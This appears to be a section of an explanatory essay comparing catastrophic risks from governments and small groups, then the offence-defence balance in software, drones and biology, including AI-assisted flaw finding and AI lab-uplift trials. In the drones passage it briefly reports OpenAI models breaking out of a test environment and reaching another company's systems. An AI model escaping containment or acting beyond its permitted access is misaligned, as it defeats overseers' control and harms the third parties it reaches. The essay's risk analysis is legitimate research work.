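| Do antidotes arrive in time? | The delay between a new danger and a widely available defence gets shorter | The delay stays the same or grows, even as research speeds up |
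| Do richer societies buy enough safety? | Spending against catastrophe rises faster than income, even among rivals | Spending stays low, or governments cut safety to keep up with rivals |
| Does openness expose mistakes? | Outside critics regularly find serious dangers before an accident | Attackers make more use of published research than critics and defenders do |

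## Are governments or small groups the greater danger?

People who fear a lone attacker with a deadly virus tend to want stronger policing, while people who fear governments want limits on state power. Each remedy can make the other danger worse. A government that watches everyone can more easily oppress its own people or fight a long war, and one too weak to do these things may also be too weak to guard its laboratories. The dispute between Bostrom and advocates of smaller or weaker states therefore depends partly on which danger is greater.

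Governments are dangerous because fear or ambition could lead quite ordinary leaders to attack. Bostrom points out that it would not be very alarming for a handful of actors to be able to launch a nuclear first strike if only one in a million such actors would choose to. The danger from private individuals depends mainly on how many of them could destroy a city, because hardly any want to.

### Counting potential attackers

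The number of successful attempts by small groups each year is roughly the number of capable people multiplied by the share who try and by the chance that an attempt succeeds. The table assumes that one capable person in a million tries each year and that one attempt in ten succeeds.

| Capable people | Expected attempts a year | Expected successes a year | Chance of at least one success in a year |
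|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.3% |
| 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 3 million | 3 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 30 million | 30 | 3 | 95% |

The risk rises from one row to the next only because more people have the ability, not because anyone becomes more malicious or more skilled. Even the 0.3 per cent annual risk in the first row adds up to about 26 per cent over a century.

One in a million is also close to Bostrom's figure for the apocalyptic residual, but he counts people who would cause mass destruction if it were easy. Many of them might never act if it took a year of work. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) assumes that of the people willing to spend a month trying to make a biological weapon, about a third would continue for three months and only 8 per cent for a year. Making a technology easier to use can therefore increase both the number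 of people able to cause mass destruction and the share of willing people who try.

Righetti applies this kind of arithmetic to attacks in which one to five people make a virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people.

| | Today's conditions | If AI gave much more help with laboratory work and planning |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make a suitable virus and overcome the practical obstacles | about 89,000 | about 981,000 |
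| Yearly chance of such an epidemic | 0.15% | about 1% |
| Range for that chance | 0.02% to 1.4% | 0.15% to 13% |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The second column shows a hypothetical case in which AI enables an extra 10 per cent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and nobody adds new safeguards. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the estimates and gave somewhat lower figures, in which the yearly chance rises from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent.

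The likely attacker also changes. In Righetti's central estimates, people with doctorates in laboratory biology account for roughly 70 per cent of the risk today, because they are more likely to succeed and, he assumes, more likely to try. In the AI scenario, people without those doctorates account for roughly 80 per cent of the risk, so checks on laboratory staff would miss most of it.

Righetti's central estimate is that such an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people. Civilisational devastation, as Bostrom defines it, would require about 1.2 billion deaths, so a technology could make such epidemics fairly common without creating a type 1 vulnerability.

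Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, estimate the chance of much larger attacks by extending the pattern of past ones. In the data they use, attacks with ten times as many casualties are about a third as common. If that pattern held for the largest attacks, about one biological or chemical attack in 35,000 would kill 1.2 billion people. With one attack a year, the yearly risk would be about 0.003 per cent. But no past attack has come near that size, and a new technology could change the pattern completely.

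### Why the number of steps matters

A government can hire specialists for every part of a weapons programme, while an amateur has to get each part right alone. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, model an attack as a chain of steps that all have to succeed. They find that powerful actors are the more likely source of a biological disaster, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But as the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly become more likely than powerful ones to cause one.

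Suppose ten governments and 100,000 amateurs each try to build a weapon that takes ten steps, and each government has a 90 per cent chance of completing each step while each amateur has a 30 per cent chance. Three or four governments should succeed and probably no amateurs, since the expected number is 0.6. If the weapon takes only five steps, about six governments and 243 amateurs should succeed. Halving the number of steps therefore less than doubles the expected number of successful governments but multiplies the expected number of successful amateurs by about 400.

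This helps explain how people can agree about the past and disagree about the future. The forum post *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* attributes the rarity and small scale of past bioterrorism mostly to technological limits. It places most of the future risk with small groups, because many people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the means became widely available. That follows if technology removes all the hard steps, but if one remains, making the others easier may not increase the risk much.

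### Who belongs to the apocalyptic residual?

Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, and a worked example supports this. Suppose 8,300 people, one in a million worldwide, would use a destructive new technology, and nobody knows how many of them it would take to end civilisation. Bostrom treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely, so the number needed is about as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 100 and 1,000.

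Reducing 8,300 people to one takes about 13 halvings. If the number needed lies somewhere in that range, each halving removes about a thirteenth, or 8 per cent, of the original risk. Removing half the risk would require reducing the 8,300 to about 91.

The estimate applies to a technology that almost anyone can use. While few people can use a technology, changing motives helps much more. If half as many people were willing to attack, the yearly risk in the first row of the earlier table would halve, from 0.3 to 0.15 per cent. In the last row it would fall only from 95 to 78 per cent, and an attack within a few years would still be almost certain.

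In a comment on Bostrom in the journal *Global Policy*, Ćirković calls for research into what puts people in this group. He argues that experiences and ideologies can draw people in or out of it. He mainly suspects totalitarianism, and calls its influence the "Ye Wenjie effect", after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If he is right, a surveillance system that became oppressive could create more of the people it was meant to catch.

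A novel is weak evidence for this, and some of the best-known real cases came from democracies. Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", was a former mathematics professor in the United States, and the cult Aum Shinrikyo formed in Japan. Ćirković includes totalitarian ideologies as well as governments, which could cover Aum, whose leader demanded total obedience, but an explanation that broad is hard to test.

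Researchers also need to explain why so few people attack. David Manheim, who studies catastrophic risks, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that most people don't want to be terrorists and are busy with other things. People who do want to be terrorists rarely have the necessary expertise and resources. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, worries that AI could supply the expertise. This would matter most if many people with the motive have so far lacked only the skill. Aum is the best-documented case of a group with plenty of motive.

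### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum had about 10,000 followers in Japan in the mid-1990s and claimed many more in Russia. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalyptic war and decided to help bring it about. Righetti cites estimates that the cult was worth between $500 million and $2 billion in today's money and spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction. Its chief biologist had been a graduate student in virology at Kyoto University.

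Starting in 1990, the cult tried several times to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax, but it is not known to have killed anyone with either. Contamination probably spoiled its botulinum, and its anthrax was a harmless strain used in vaccines. It also looked for uranium in Australia and asked about buying a nuclear warhead in Russia.

Aum had more success with chemical weapons. It released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo underground in March 1995. The two attacks killed about twenty people and injured thousands. The underground attack could have been much worse, but the sarin was hastily made and impure, and members released it crudely.

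Simpler methods have been far deadlier. Al-Qaeda spent about $900,000 in today's money on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed almost 3,000 people. That is about $300 per death, compared with about $3 million per death for Aum's weapons programme. Most terrorists who want to kill as many people as possible have had good reason to choose guns, bombs or vehicles.

Aum's record supports both sides. The cult had money and scientists but failed to produce a working biological weapon in five years of effort, so the technical barriers were real. However, it kept trying after repeated failures, and a similar group might succeed with today's biology, or with an expert adviser available at any hour.

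### Does AI help novices in the laboratory?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a limited version of that question, run in the summer of 2025. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned about half to use the internet without AI, and the rest to use the internet and leading AI models with some of the usual safety filters off. The participants received no scientific training or instructions. They attempted tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus, but worked with one not known to cause disease.

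Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the other group (6.6 per cent). That gap is too small to mean anything. The AI group did make more progress on almost every intermediate step. When Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

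So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on biology problems that people could solve at a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it. On three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, they also beat experts who had only the internet. The AI models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, which suggests the novices were not using them well. Almost 90 per cent of participants said safeguards gave them little difficulty.

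The second study used only 57 people and no laboratory, so it shows that AI can supply knowledge but doesn't show whether a novice can use it. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the virologist Michael Imperiale similarly argues that working out why a delicate experiment has failed, and how to fix it, takes more than a textbook.

The participants in the laboratory trial lacked practical skill, but the AI models had also often given them wrong advice. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a new analysis of the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials for one task. The notebooks showed that only 29 of them had used an approach that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. Models from 2026 no longer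 make several of the mistakes that the AI models made in the trial.

Among people who took a workable approach, about 41 per cent therefore succeeded, though this group may have been more able than the rest. Jia, Bostock and Mak go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest ways to misuse biology require only basic laboratory skills, in which case inexperience is a weak safeguard.

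Forecasters had expected AI to help much more than it did. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the trial's results. The median prediction for the AI group was 27 per cent, and the virologists were the least accurate, at 40 per cent. After learning the results, the respondents lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, including one caused by a laboratory accident, from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. If a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, their median estimate would be 0.7 per cent.

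The laboratory trial could understate the danger, because a real attacker might work for longer than eight weeks and use a better model. It could also overstate the danger, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and the participants did not have to hide from the police. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* acknowledges that nobody yet knows which error is larger.

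### What governments have done

Governments have killed far more people than any small group has. The Second World War killed at least 70 million people, about 3 per cent of humanity. The political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments also killed 169 million people outside combat between 1900 and 1987, or about 1.9 million a year, through massacres, labour camps and deliberate starvation. The Global Terrorism Database records roughly 400,000 deaths from terrorism from 1970 to 2017, or about 8,500 a year, and large insurgent armies caused many of them.

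Critics think some of Rummel's figures are much too high. But even if his total were three times too large, governments would have killed more than 70 times as many people a year as terrorists did. Kemp's theory that hierarchies reward ruthless people could explain part of this difference, although governments also had far more soldiers and weapons.

The historical record is strong evidence that governments are willing to kill on a vast scale, but weaker evidence about who will be most dangerous in future, because small groups have never had comparable means. Neither has yet caused civilisational devastation by Bostrom's definition, although governments have come close to a war that might have.

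On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. According to one officer on board, the captain ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and a senior officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped talk him out of it. In November 1979, American computers showed a huge Soviet attack because somebody had run a training exercise on the live system. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

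Historians disagree about how close any of these incidents came to war. In each case somebody checked or hesitated, and if Arkhipov or Petrov had not, someone else might have done so later. But even small risks add up. If four such incidents each had a 5 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 19 per cent.

Governments have also come much closer than terrorists to using disease as an effective weapon. Japan's Unit 731 killed thousands of prisoners in experiments during the 1930s and 1940s, and its attacks with plague and other diseases killed many more people in China. The Rhodesian government's chemical and biological programme killed hundreds of African nationalists in the 1970s.

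| Programme | Estimated spending |
|---|---|
| Soviet Union, biological weapons | $35 billion |
| United States, biological weapons | $700 million |
| Iraq, biological weapons | $80 million |
| Aum Shinrikyo, all weapons of mass destruction | $60 million |
| South Africa, biological weapons | $30 million |

Money alone does not explain Aum's failure. Iraq spent only slightly more than Aum on biological weapons, according to the estimates Righetti cites, but it filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. It could employ trained specialists openly and did not have to hide from its own police.

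Government programmes can also cause a disaster without anyone deciding to attack. The influenza virus that spread worldwide in 1977 was almost identical to strains from the 1950s, so some scientists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. The former American defence official Rebecca Hersman and the biosecurity researcher Cassidy Nelson argue that concern about AI focuses too heavily on lone attackers. In a passage quoted in Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, they warn that this leaves the threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined".

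Some attackers belong in both categories. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the attacker was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army laboratory that studied defences against biological weapons. He died before any trial, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove the case. If the FBI was right, government training, equipment and anthrax enabled a lone attacker to succeed where Aum had failed.

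### When a strong state falls apart

The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 removed one of the two governments most able to destroy civilisation. It left behind nearly 30,000 nuclear warheads in several new countries, more than 1,000 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, and tens of thousands of weapons scientists whose pay was losing its value or not arriving. Losing 0.1 per cent of that uranium, about a tonne, would have put enough material for dozens of bombs out of state control.

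In 1992 an engineer at a research institute near Moscow stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and the police found it by chance when they arrested his neighbours for another theft. In 1993 a naval officer stole fuel containing about 4.5 kilograms of enriched uranium from a store near Murmansk. An investigator said potatoes were better guarded. Aum was recruiting in Russia at the time and bought a military helicopter there.

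American senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress in late 1991 to let the government spend up to $400 million of the defence budget on securing and destroying Soviet weapons. Over the next two decades the Nunn-Lugar programme paid for better fences, locks and storage, and helped deactivate more than 7,600 warheads. In 1994 an American team flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of a poorly protected factory in Kazakhstan. A related international centre paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research, so they would have less reason to work for other governments or terrorists.

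No terrorist group is known to have obtained a nuclear weapon. The programme may have prevented it, or the danger may have been smaller than people feared. The thefts show that material could get out, but most of the known thieves had no buyer, and a buyer would still have needed to build a bomb. Many Russian officers and scientists also stayed at their posts without regular pay.

The Soviet collapse did not end the danger of nuclear war either. In January 1995 Russian radar operators thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an American missile, and President Yeltsin's aides brought him the briefcase used to order a nuclear attack. But the end of the Cold War made it possible to cut the world's nuclear stockpile, which has shrunk by more than four-fifths since its 1986 peak, to roughly 12,000 warheads.

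Advocates of weaker states can fairly reply that none of them proposes a sudden collapse, and that a government can remove its weapons before it gives up power. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before white-minority rule ended in 1994, so the new government had none to guard. The Soviet republics had no time to do this before the Soviet Union collapsed, and they depended on help from another powerful state.

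A Nunn-Lugar programme for biology would be harder than one for nuclear weapons. Inspectors can weigh uranium and count warheads, but a stolen microbe can multiply, and scientists who leave the country take their knowledge with them. If a state with a large biological programme collapsed, outsiders might never know whether they had secured everything.

### When small groups might overtake governments

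On present evidence, governments are the greater danger unless nuclear war is very unlikely. Suppose a nuclear war would kill 100 million people. If the chance of one is 1 per cent a year, the expected toll is a million deaths a year, about 70 times Righetti's central estimate for lone attackers with much better AI. If the chance is 0.01 per cent a year, the expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year, slightly below that estimate. The comparison depends more on the disputed probability of nuclear war than on anything the laboratory trials have measured.

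Governments are closer than small groups to being able to devastate civilisation. A 2022 study led by Lili Xia estimated that a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people, because smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Other scientists dispute how much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere. But the weapons for such a war already exist, whereas nobody has shown that a small group could make a virus able to kill a billion people. Righetti estimates that even if a group succeeded in making and releasing a virus, it would have only about a one-in-five chance of starting an epidemic.

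That could change quickly if a few remaining steps became easy. GovAI recommends repeating the laboratory trials about every six months and starting to test how much AI helps experts. Expert trials matter because trained biologists account for most of the present risk from lone attackers, and a small increase in their chances of success could be dangerous well before novices can do anything similar. Researchers could also check whether the share of people who attempt such attacks stays constant as the work becomes easier, since motives are an especially uncertain part of Righetti's estimates.

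Nobody can run a comparable experiment on governments. Historians may find more near misses in the archives, and inspectors may find hidden weapons programmes, but usually only years later. Governments could publish more about false alarms and laboratory accidents without revealing how their weapons work.

If dangerous capabilities spread, small groups would add to the danger from governments, which would have the same capabilities and more money. A frightened government might also blame a rival for a private group's attack and retaliate. Measures that work whoever is responsible, such as clean indoor air and secure laboratories, are therefore useful even while it is unclear which danger is greater. Stronger policing and weaker states are riskier, because each could reduce one danger while increasing the other.

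## Does defence keep up with attack as technology advances?

Clean air and secure laboratories protect people whoever the attacker is, but only while the protection keeps up with the weapons. The *offence-defence balance* is how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount of an attacker's spending. Suppose an attacker needs a $3 million force to defeat an army that cost $1 million. Each dollar of defence then offsets three dollars of attack, and the balance favours defence. If a new weapon lets the attacker defeat the same army with $250,000, the defender must spend four dollars to offset each dollar of attack.

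Buterin's d/acc programme assumes that people can shift the balance between attack and defence by choosing which technologies to develop. In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Tabarrok (2023) is sceptical of large shifts, citing a graph of deaths in conflict with no clear long-run trend. A reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, objects that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. For example, nuclear weapons made cities much easier to destroy than to protect, but no government has used one in war since 1945.

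### Attackers may gain first and defenders later

The example of the $3 million force assumes that scale makes no difference, so $6 million would be just enough to defeat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that scale often does make a difference. A wall along half of a border gives little protection, because an invader can go round it. Doubling its length closes the gap, which makes the wall far more than twice as useful. France did not extend its fortified Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France might have done better if both countries had had twice as much to spend.

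They apply the same reasoning to software. Security researchers call a flaw a "zero-day" if an attacker could use it and the people responsible for the software don't yet know about it. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, and the attacker finds *A* of them and the defender *D*, each at random. The expected number of zero-days is:

zero-days = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share the defender has missed. The table shows the results for a program with 100 flaws when both sides increase their efforts equally.

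| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender misses | Zero-days the attacker can expect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 25 | 75% | 19 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 75 | 25% | 19 |
| 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 0% | 0 |

When an attacker and a defender both search a piece of software for flaws, extra effort on both sides helps the attacker at first, because the two searches rarely find the same flaws. Once each side has found half of the flaws, further effort by both helps the defender. If the software has 100 flaws and the defender has found 50, the attacker has to find only two to expect one zero-day, a flaw the defender has missed, but would have to find all 100 if the defender had found 99.

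Real software differs from the model in ways that could help either side. Programmers keep adding code, which brings new flaws, so a defender may never reach the bottom row. But if both sides search with similar tools, they will find more of the same flaws, which helps the defender. In the extreme case where both find the same 50, the attacker has no zero-days.

The model also assumes that a defender who finds a flaw has dealt with it, which turned out in 2026 to be its least realistic assumption.

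### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It gave defenders a head start by sharing the model with them but not with the public, under a programme described in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company named 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million worth of free use.

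The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It found another in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. Within weeks the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier.

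In June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these new members could affect more than 100 million people.

### Was the model really better at finding flaws?

Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills. For example, an attacker who finds a mistake in how a program uses memory might still have to work out which input would let them take control of the computer. In June, the research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence on both skills in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and reached different conclusions about them.

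There is strong evidence of a jump in AI models' ability to exploit software flaws. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, most of them measuring this ability, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a likely range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

The gain in finding flaws is harder to judge. Across 21 large organisations, newly recorded severe flaws were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for far more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The start-up AISLE says that even some small models anyone can download could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program. The model also examined curl, a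 heavily checked piece of software for transferring data that other AI tools had already searched. Only one of its five reports identified a real vulnerability, which was minor.

Defenders can benefit from finding flaws without knowing how to exploit them, while attackers need both skills. A working exploit does help a defender by proving that a flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages in finding flaws were fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious. That judgement was still far from reliable. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that Claude rated 91.5 per cent of flaws as high or critical, while the software's maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 per cent of the same flaws.

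### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, which anyone may use and which volunteers often maintain. These were the figures on 2 November:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
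| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Known to be repaired | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore repaired about 12 per cent of the 5,087 flaws reported to them. Some of these may be false alarms, because Anthropic sent 3,225 reports without an outside review. The company may also have missed some repairs, since maintainers don't always announce them. But it accepts that the shortage of people to check and repair flaws is a problem. Severe flaws took an average of two weeks to repair in the spring, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

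Maintainers have recently made about 100 repairs a month. At that pace, they would need more than three and a half years to deal with the remaining 4,458 reports, even if no more arrived. In the model's terms, a defender who finds all 100 flaws but repairs only 12 leaves 88 open to an attacker who finds them independently.

Companies can move much faster with their own code. In three weeks, business customers used a publicly available Claude model to repair more than 2,100 flaws. They could change the software themselves instead of having to persuade a volunteer to read a report. So the slow pace in open-source software is due at least as much to how people organise and pay for the work as to what the technology can do. Many Glasswing partners now also use AI to write repairs, but somebody still has to check that a repair doesn't break anything else.

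### How long the head start lasted

A head start helps defenders only if they repair the important flaws before attackers get similar tools. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months. Anthropic itself released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after the Glasswing announcement, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Later that month, it switched off its most advanced models because of an American export order, but the public can now use newer ones.

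These safeguards still separate defenders from attackers to some extent. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for three levels of less restricted access to Anthropic's models. Models that people can download and run themselves require no such application. Britain's AI Security Institute found that two of the best downloadable models were four to five months behind comparable closed ones on hacking tasks, whereas the gap in its 2025 tests was six to ten months. The comparison did not include the jump made by Mythos Preview.

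Moonshot's downloadable Kimi K3, released in July, was still well behind the best closed models on the hardest work. In a test with 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 of the flaws.

Downloadable models help defenders too. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and reached the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Hugging Face used downloadable models to help fight off the attack.

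### Removing hacking from a model's training

Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't restrict what they do with it, so any protection has to be in the model from the start. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, by removing material related to cyberattacks from the model's training while keeping general programming. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, the model scored 81.0 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the filtering, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

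The filtered model failed twice as often, on 19 per cent of the test instead of 9.5 per cent, but it still outperformed its predecessor. Many of the skills needed to attack a program are also needed to write or repair one, which limits what a developer can remove without making the model worse at ordinary programming.

An attacker can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 81 per cent chance of success, two attempts would give a 96 per cent chance of at least one success. Retrying would help less if the model failed the same difficult tasks every time. Somebody with enough skill and computing power could also train the downloaded model on the missing material. Filtering is therefore better at delaying attackers than at permanently denying them a capability. It also makes the model less useful to a small organisation that wants to check its own old software.

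### Why slow organisations can lose when the best defenders gain

Large technology companies can use AI to check code before they release it. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, are more worried about "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, have few security staff and are slow to install security updates. In a British government survey they cite, only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40 per cent used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password.

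Neglecting security has often been a reasonable gamble, because skilled attackers were scarce and went after more valuable targets. Suppose an attack on a small firm has a 2 per cent chance of earning £5,000, an average of £100. If an attempt takes £1,000 worth of a skilled person's time, nobody motivated by money will bother. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre put the cost of a full AI attempt on a simulated company network at about £65. No public model could complete that attack at the time, but if an AI attack on the small firm had a similar cost and a 2 per cent chance of success, it would be worth attempting.

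Progress by the best defenders can put slower ones in more danger. When a software company publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the weakness, then attack anyone who hasn't installed the fix. One Palo Alto Networks release in spring 2026 contained more than five times as many fixes as usual, so customers who delayed installing it were left with more than five times the usual number of newly publicised weaknesses.

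Defenders' speed matters more as attackers get faster. Murphy and Stone cite research that found it took about three weeks on average to turn a flaw into a working exploit. The table compares that with a case in which AI cuts the time to one day, assuming attackers start work when the repair comes out.

| When the organisation installs the repair | Days exposed if an exploit takes 21 days | Days exposed if it takes 1 day |
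|---|---|---|
| After 1 day | 0 | 0 |
| After 14 days | 0 | 13 |
| After 60 days | 39 | 59 |

An organisation that takes two weeks to fix each serious flaw would go from no exposure to almost two weeks of it each time. Most British businesses don't aim to fix flaws that quickly, and only the fastest organisations would be as safe as before.

Some of the leaders' progress reaches everyone else. Phones and browsers can update automatically, and a firm that rents its computing from Google benefits from Google's security. But many firms also run their own software that nobody else will repair. Murphy and Stone expect these firms to spend more on security mainly after attackers have done substantial damage. A company that loses its customers' data often pays only a small part of what the loss costs them, so it has too little reason to act earlier.

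The damage so far suggests that basic precautions still work. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to carry out most of an attack on about 30 organisations, but it got into only a few. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the AI-run campaigns seen up to August 2026 relied on the same basic weaknesses as most other intrusions. AI has made these weaknesses easier to exploit, but it has not yet given attackers a way into well-maintained systems.

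### Missiles and drones

Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to win at high levels of spending only if they can cover every point of attack. They doubt that this is possible against missiles. If each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target, and the defender fires one at each incoming missile, two missiles out of ten get through. If both sides fire 100 times as many, 200 out of 1,000 get through. Firing two interceptors at each missile would reduce this to 40 but double the cost. The defender also can't keep adding interceptors, because they would get in one another's way.

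Drones may be different, because defending drones can coordinate closely, hover around a target and perhaps each destroy several attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible but far from certain that very large swarms would eventually favour the defender.

For now, much depends on the cost per interception, which is the price of an interceptor divided by its chance of success. A Patriot missile costs roughly $4 million. At an 80 per cent success rate, each interception costs $5 million, or 125 times the price of a $40,000 attack drone. Ukraine has built interceptor drones for a few thousand dollars each. If one costs $3,000 and works half the time, each interception costs $6,000, or 15 per cent of the price of the attack drone. A cheaper interceptor can therefore shift the cost advantage to the defender even if the attacker's weapon stays the same.

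Comparing the price of a missile with the price of a drone leaves out the cost of radar and crews, and the value of what the defender is protecting. Spending $5 million to stop a $40,000 drone may be sensible if the drone would have destroyed a $100 million power station, but a country that has to do this thousands of times will run out of missiles.

### Biology

According to a study cited in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), attack has the advantage over defence in biology. The report also notes that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

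Defence is likely to be harder in biology than in software. A programmer can copy a finished repair to a billion computers for almost nothing, but vaccinating a billion people requires a billion doses. Vaccines also take longer to test. Severe flaws in Anthropic's programme took two weeks to repair on average, while the first fully tested Covid vaccine took most of a year, which was exceptionally fast for a vaccine.

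Biology also gives defenders two advantages. A biological attacker needs materials and a laboratory, while a hacker may need only a laptop. Defenders also need to protect only enough people to make the outbreak shrink, whereas one unrepaired software flaw may be enough for an attacker to take over a whole network.

Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for future research, so their result for software is not evidence that more spending on biology would eventually favour defence. Software and biology differ in the features their model depends on.

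| | Software | Missiles and drones | Pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|
| What defenders have to cover | A limited number of flaws, though new code adds more | Every incoming weapon | Enough people to stop the spread |
| Cost of protecting one more target | Almost nothing once a repair exists | More interceptors | Another dose, mask or filter |
| Main source of delay | Checking and installing repairs | Making enough interceptors | Testing, manufacture and delivery |
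| What happens if one attack succeeds | Harm ranges from a stolen file to a power cut | Harm ranges from one damaged building to a destroyed city | The infection may spread to other countries |

A balance that favours defence may also be worth less in some fields than in others. A defence that stops 99 per cent of attacks would be excellent against ordinary drones, but would still let through ten out of 1,000 nuclear missiles.

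### What to measure

Finding more flaws doesn't show that defenders are winning. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defenders find more flaws in every row of the table, including the rows where attackers gain. Defenders need to know what share of the flaws they have found, which they can estimate by comparing two independent searches. If one team finds 50 flaws in a program, another finds 40, and 20 are the same, the program probably has about 50 × 40 / 20, or 100. If only two are the same, it probably has about 1,000, of which the teams have found less than a tenth. The teams would have to use different methods, because two copies of the same AI model would tend to find the same flaws and make the search look more complete than it was.

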